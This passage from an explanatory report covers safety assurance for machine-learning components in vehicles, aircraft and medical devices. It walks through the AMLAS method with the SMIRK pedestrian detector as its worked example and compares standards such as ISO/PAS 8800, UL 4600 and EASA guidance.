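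Braking protects cars against only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also report American Automobile Association tests in which current automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. A stopped car may also block other vehicles. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders.

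A fallback can also be unusable because there is too little time to switch to it. Winther and Fredriksen say that a plant without a separate shutdown system can rely on a monitor only if the plant's state changes slowly enough for the monitor to transfer control. The F-15's first monitor, for example, acted too late to keep the simulated aircraft within its limits.

### Which functions a guard can cover

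The safety argument can rely on a conventional guard if the guard can detect the hazard without machine learning, a safe fallback exists, and there is time to use it. The table applies these conditions to some examples.

| Function | What the guard must detect | Fallback | Is a conventional guard enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a drone in its permitted area | The drone's position | Turn back | Yes |
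| Run a chemical plant efficiently | Temperature and pressure | Shut down | Yes, if the shutdown system is independent |
| Avoid a parked truck | That something is there | Brake | Yes, within the speeds that visibility allows |
| Avoid a person stepping off the kerb | Where the person will go | Brake | Only at low speed, or with frequent needless braking |
| Stop at a red light | The colour of the light | Brake | No, unless the light sends its state to the car |
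| Find a tumour on a scan | The tumour | A doctor examines the scan | No, unless a doctor examines every scan |

For the first three functions, the case for keeping the old methods is strong, and a manufacturer would find it harder to assure the network instead. Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving, and that developers are then "stuck" if they cannot assure it.

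A network that reads traffic lights must therefore be assured directly. A lidar guard does not reduce the number of red lights the network must detect in testing. The guard can still detect a car crossing the junction, but it may do so too late for the vehicle to stop.

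## Standards and safety cases for machine learning, 2019 to 2026

A conventional guard cannot check whether a network has read a traffic light correctly, so a manufacturer needs other reasons to trust the network. Engineers and regulators now ask for evidence that the manufacturer can produce for a learned system: requirements on the training data, records of the training, test results for each operating condition, and monitoring after release.

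In 2019, Fang and Johnson found three gaps in earlier attempts to assure the safety of neural networks. A network could pass every test in the existing standards and still behave unsafely. Some new safety arguments made claims without explaining how anyone could test them, such as that a network was robust to changes in its surroundings. Others claimed that a detector's remaining errors were acceptable without showing how those errors affected the safety of the vehicle.

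AMLAS, the University of York's method for building safety cases, tries to close these gaps. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and fill in a template for one part of the safety case. If a stage fails, they go back to an earlier one. The method mainly covers offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples and stops learning before it enters service. The developers of the SMIRK braking system followed all six stages, so their pedestrian detector shows what each one produces.

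### From a hazard to a number

In Stage 1, engineers assign the network its share of the vehicle's safety requirements. In York's example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The requirement would be the same for any technology. Engineers can set less demanding requirements for the network if a conventional component or a human driver provides a backup, but they must allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

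Stage 2 turns this requirement into measurable quantities. The detector might have to place each pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position and find people with at least 93% accuracy, in any pose and across a defined range of lighting. Experts then check, by review or simulation, whether a system that meets these figures would be safe. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a simple accuracy score can hide differences in harm. Reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30, but each counts as one error.

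AMLAS takes the vehicle's safety requirements as an input without checking whether they are right. It records their correctness as an assumption, which the safety case for the whole vehicle must justify. In SMIRK's tests, Borg and colleagues simulated 25 encounters with a pedestrian. The system braked at the first possible moment in all of them but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and although the detector met its requirement, the car had barely slowed when it hit them.

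### Data requirements in place of a specification

Since nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, stage 3 sets requirements for the data, which must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The table gives some of SMIRK's requirements.

| Quality | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Relevant | Every image shows a road from the position of the car's camera |
| Complete | Pedestrians appear at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h |
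| Balanced | The data represent both sexes and different ages fairly, and some images contain no pedestrian |
| Accurate | The box marking a pedestrian contains the whole person and is at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension |

Each requirement guards against a known kind of failure. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that was trained on data mostly (93.6%) from men, so it might be less accurate for women. They also cite a study in which a model for eye disease made 30% fewer errors after the three specialists labelling the images settled each label by adjudication instead of majority vote.

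Completeness is the hardest quality to achieve. In another York example, a network must recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations (43 × 7 × 7 × 8). A count might show that the data include no 40 mph sign half hidden in light rain in the early morning. Engineers can interpret this gap, unlike an inactive neuron, so they can collect the missing images or explain why they don't need them. But they cannot use the count to find a condition that nobody thought to list.

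Images without pedestrians caused a particular problem for SMIRK because a simulated road contains only what someone has put there, not the bins, signs and animals that fill a real one. The team found that the detector needed some images of cylinders in its training data to learn to tell people from simple shapes. Borg and colleagues say it is still an open question how to specify such negative examples for simulated data.

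### Control of training in place of code review

Reviewers can examine the decisions that led to a network's weights, although they cannot read the weights as they would code. Stage 4 requires a development log that records and justifies the model type, training settings and software tools. The developers then test candidate networks on data they did not use for training.

SMIRK's log records decisions that a reviewer can question, such as how the team split its development images. The team used about 80% for training and 20% for choosing settings. It kept frames from the same video in the same group, because nearly identical frames in both groups would have made the network look better than it was.

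The team also had to decide what counts as a correct detection. It compared the network's box around a pedestrian with the true box:

overlap score = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

A detection counts as correct if its overlap score is 0.5 or more. If the network's box lies entirely within the true one but covers only 40% of it, the score is 0.4, and the result counts as a false detection even though the network has found the pedestrian. The usual selection score in YOLOv5, the software behind the detector, favours networks that draw tighter boxes. The team replaced it with a simpler score, partly so that assessors could understand it.

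A log records how a network was made but not what it learned. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 described earlier would have had identical logs except for the random seed, yet their accuracy on pixelated images varied widely.

### Performance claims by condition in place of proof

In stage 5 of AMLAS, people who did not develop the network test it on data the developers have never seen, looking for realistic cases that might make it fail. AMLAS also accepts formal proofs, but developers must justify why the properties they prove adequately represent the safety requirements.

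For SMIRK, engineers from another company ran the detector on 208,884 images, first alone and then with the second network, which rejects unfamiliar images. The table gives their main results.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
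| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. The second network corrected this but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. In the published breakdown, about 92% of the additional misses were in images of the only man in these tests, a construction worker. The detector had recognised him, but the second network rejected him as too unlike the people in the training images. The miss rate for him rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, still within the 7% limit.

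The limit in the last row comes from the written requirement, which allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. In the results of the same paper, Borg and colleagues use a limit of 3% and so report that the system passed with 2.3%, although it failed the written requirement. The difference between the limits may be a clerical error, but it determines whether the safety case supports its claim.

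Separate results for each condition can also reveal a weakness that barely affects the average. The detector missed 16% of pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view, and the complete system missed 22%. These images made up only 0.5% of the total. The team recorded the weakness, but the 7% limit did not apply to this group separately.

The number of images also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the pedestrian tests used only three simulated people in 1,848 scenes, and consecutive frames from one scene are far from independent. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that occur without any malfunction, requires developers to search for unknown hazardous situations and estimate how likely the remaining ones are. Tests on a fixed list of conditions cannot provide that estimate.

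### Monitoring and planned changes in place of a frozen design

Stage 6 puts the network into the vehicle and assumes that it will make mistakes. In one York example, a detector that is right in only 80% of frames decides by majority vote over several frames. If it uses five frames and its errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 94%

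But errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent. Within 80 metres, SMIRK's complete system missed about 2% of pedestrians. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4% of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more misses. The actual share was 2.3%, so voting would help less than the formula suggests.

Under SMIRK's rule for combining frames, the system keeps treating an object as an anomaly once the second network has rejected it, whatever later frames show. One wrong rejection could therefore prevent the car from braking for a real pedestrian.

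Developers must also monitor the assumptions behind the safety case. If they tested a detector only in daylight, the car can measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, extends this idea to the whole safety case through safety performance indicators, which measure whether a particular claim still holds. If a safety case includes the claim that a car misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000, but fleet data shows that it misses one in 100, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt.

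Monitoring leads to updates, and after each update some of the earlier evidence may no longer apply. AMLAS requires developers to repeat stage 6 whenever they deploy a new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get approval for some updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other significant changes still need a review.

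For example, a plan might allow the manufacturer of an eye-disease detector to retrain it for a new camera if it still finds 90% of cases. Suppose the retrained detector finds 180 of 200 cases in a test. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 94%, so the new version could be several percentage points worse than the old one. To measure the rate to within one percentage point, the manufacturer would need about 3,500 cases. Such plans are therefore much better suited to detecting common errors than rare ones.

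### What the standards cover

The main standards and regulatory documents ask for similar evidence, but they differ in legal force and in the kinds of AI they cover.

| Document | Status | Main demand | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | Published in 2024 as a preliminary specification | A safety process covering AI hazards, data, testing and monitoring | Needs to be used with other vehicle standards |
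| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Third edition, 2023 | A complete safety case, independent assessment and performance indicators | Sets no acceptable failure rate |
| EASA guidance (aviation) | Second issue, 2024; formal rules proposed in 2025 | Learning assurance for data, training and verification | Excludes learning in service; expects restrictions at the two highest software levels |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (aviation) | Draft in 2025, with publication planned for 2026 | A development and assurance process for machine learning in aircraft | First version focuses on offline supervised learning |
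| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (functional safety) | Technical report, 2024; successor TS 22440 in preparation in 2025 | Sorting AI by its use and by how well safety methods apply to it | Contains no binding requirements |
| FDA change plans (medical devices) | Final guidance, 2024; updated in 2025 | Agreed changes, tests and risk assessment | Changes must stay within the approved plan |

ISO/PAS 8800 extends the process in ISO 26262, whose software techniques fitted neural networks poorly. According to Chen and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires, among other things, attention to hazards specific to AI, clear boundaries for AI components, checks on the quality and coverage of data, and monitoring during use.

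In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence about how developers prepared the data and trained and tested the model. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), EASA's first usable guidance covered Level 1 applications, in which AI assists a person. The second issue of the guidance added systems in which people and AI work together. EASA expects to restrict learned components at the two software levels where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. A network that advises a pilot therefore has a clearer route to approval than one that lands an airliner by itself.

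Even at the lower levels, it was not obvious what evidence would satisfy the guidance. EASA managed a two-year project in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for concrete ways to comply.

The aviation industry has been writing its own standard since 2019, through a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE. The committee began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which examines why existing standards cannot reliably cover machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft of the new standard until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but a EUROCAE list of planned documents gave 31 December 2026.

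The committee's secretary is Radoslaw Zakrzewski, whose patent showed how to bound the error of a small network that replaces a table. Perception networks don't replace a table, so the committee needs other kinds of evidence for them.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can find additional methods that provide the necessary properties. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. A network that replaces a small table could belong to Class I, while a large perception network might belong to Class II or III, depending on its task and the available evidence. The planned successor is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

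### Do these methods make systems safer?

SMIRK is the most detailed public trial of AMLAS. Borg and colleagues believed it was the first comprehensive use of the method by people other than its authors. They completed the safety case in a two-year project. Its documents and code are public, so readers can find problems such as the two different limits for missed sequences. However, the team did not build a second detector without AMLAS, so the trial cannot show whether the method reduced failures.

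A team can keep excellent records while training a poor network, and a well-organised safety argument can rest on weak evidence. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes draw up a safety case to document decisions they have already made. They also criticise AMLAS for relying on manual work, requiring evidence that is expensive to produce, and focusing more on development than on systems that continue to learn in service. Borg and colleagues cite Willers and colleagues, who consider it an open question how to decide whether a safety case has adequately addressed a particular concern.

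Test results depend on the process that produced them. A test on unseen data is meaningful only if the developers had not already used that data. This can be checked through records and independent testers, but not from the test result itself.

In SMIRK, for example, the second network added 21 missed pedestrians on the developers' test images but 2,762 on the independent team's images, which showed different people. Without that separate test, the developers would have had little reason to suspect that their safety mechanism often rejected a construction worker. But the process did not correct the problem, because the system still met the 7% limit. Process evidence can make a measured failure rate more believable and help engineers find faults, but it cannot establish a rate much lower than the tests support.

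Regulators have approved some learned systems for use. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic disease without needing a doctor to interpret them. In a trial of 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, it correctly identified about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. The authorisation shows that a deep network can meet a regulator's requirements when its task is narrow, a trial can measure its errors and some errors are acceptable. A similar miss rate would be much harder to accept in a system that detects pedestrians.

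Approved products are also a poor guide to ordinary practice. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that collected 247 examples of industrial AI for Britain's workplace safety regulator. In one, a company used GPT-4 to write safety documents and reported an accuracy above 90%. The entry for assurance was "N/A", although managers reviewed the documents and the company did not use the model for high-risk operations. The survey was voluntary and its respondents varied in their knowledge of AI, so it cannot show how common such gaps are.

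In aviation, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to use and certify machine learning with confidence.

### End-to-end and pretrained models

AMLAS works best when a network's output has a clear meaning. For a pedestrian detector, engineers can label each pedestrian's position and measure how far the detector's estimate is from it. An end-to-end driving network produces a path, and several paths may be equally safe, so data requirements and errors are harder to define. The AMLAS stages can still organise the evidence, but the requirements must describe the driving as a whole.

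Vehicle standards only partly solve this problem. According to Chen and colleagues, ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety evidence and validation. In an end-to-end car, one such component may do almost all the driving. Under UL 4600, the manufacturer makes a safety case for the complete product, so it does not need to divide the software, but it must still find strong enough evidence for each claim.

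Pretrained models create gaps in the evidence on data and training. SMIRK's team trained its detector without pretrained weights, so it could document every image the detector had learned from. With downloaded weights, its data requirements would have covered only the final part of training. The gap is larger for the buyer of a language model, who usually cannot examine the supplier's data or control updates to the model.

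A manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan still depends on the supplier of its model. It can promise to test each new version before using it only if the supplier tells it about the change and lets it keep the old version in the meantime. The manufacturer can still test the finished product under each condition and monitor it in service, but it needs the supplier's cooperation to obtain evidence about the original data and training. EASA's guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning, a common final stage in training language models, for later.
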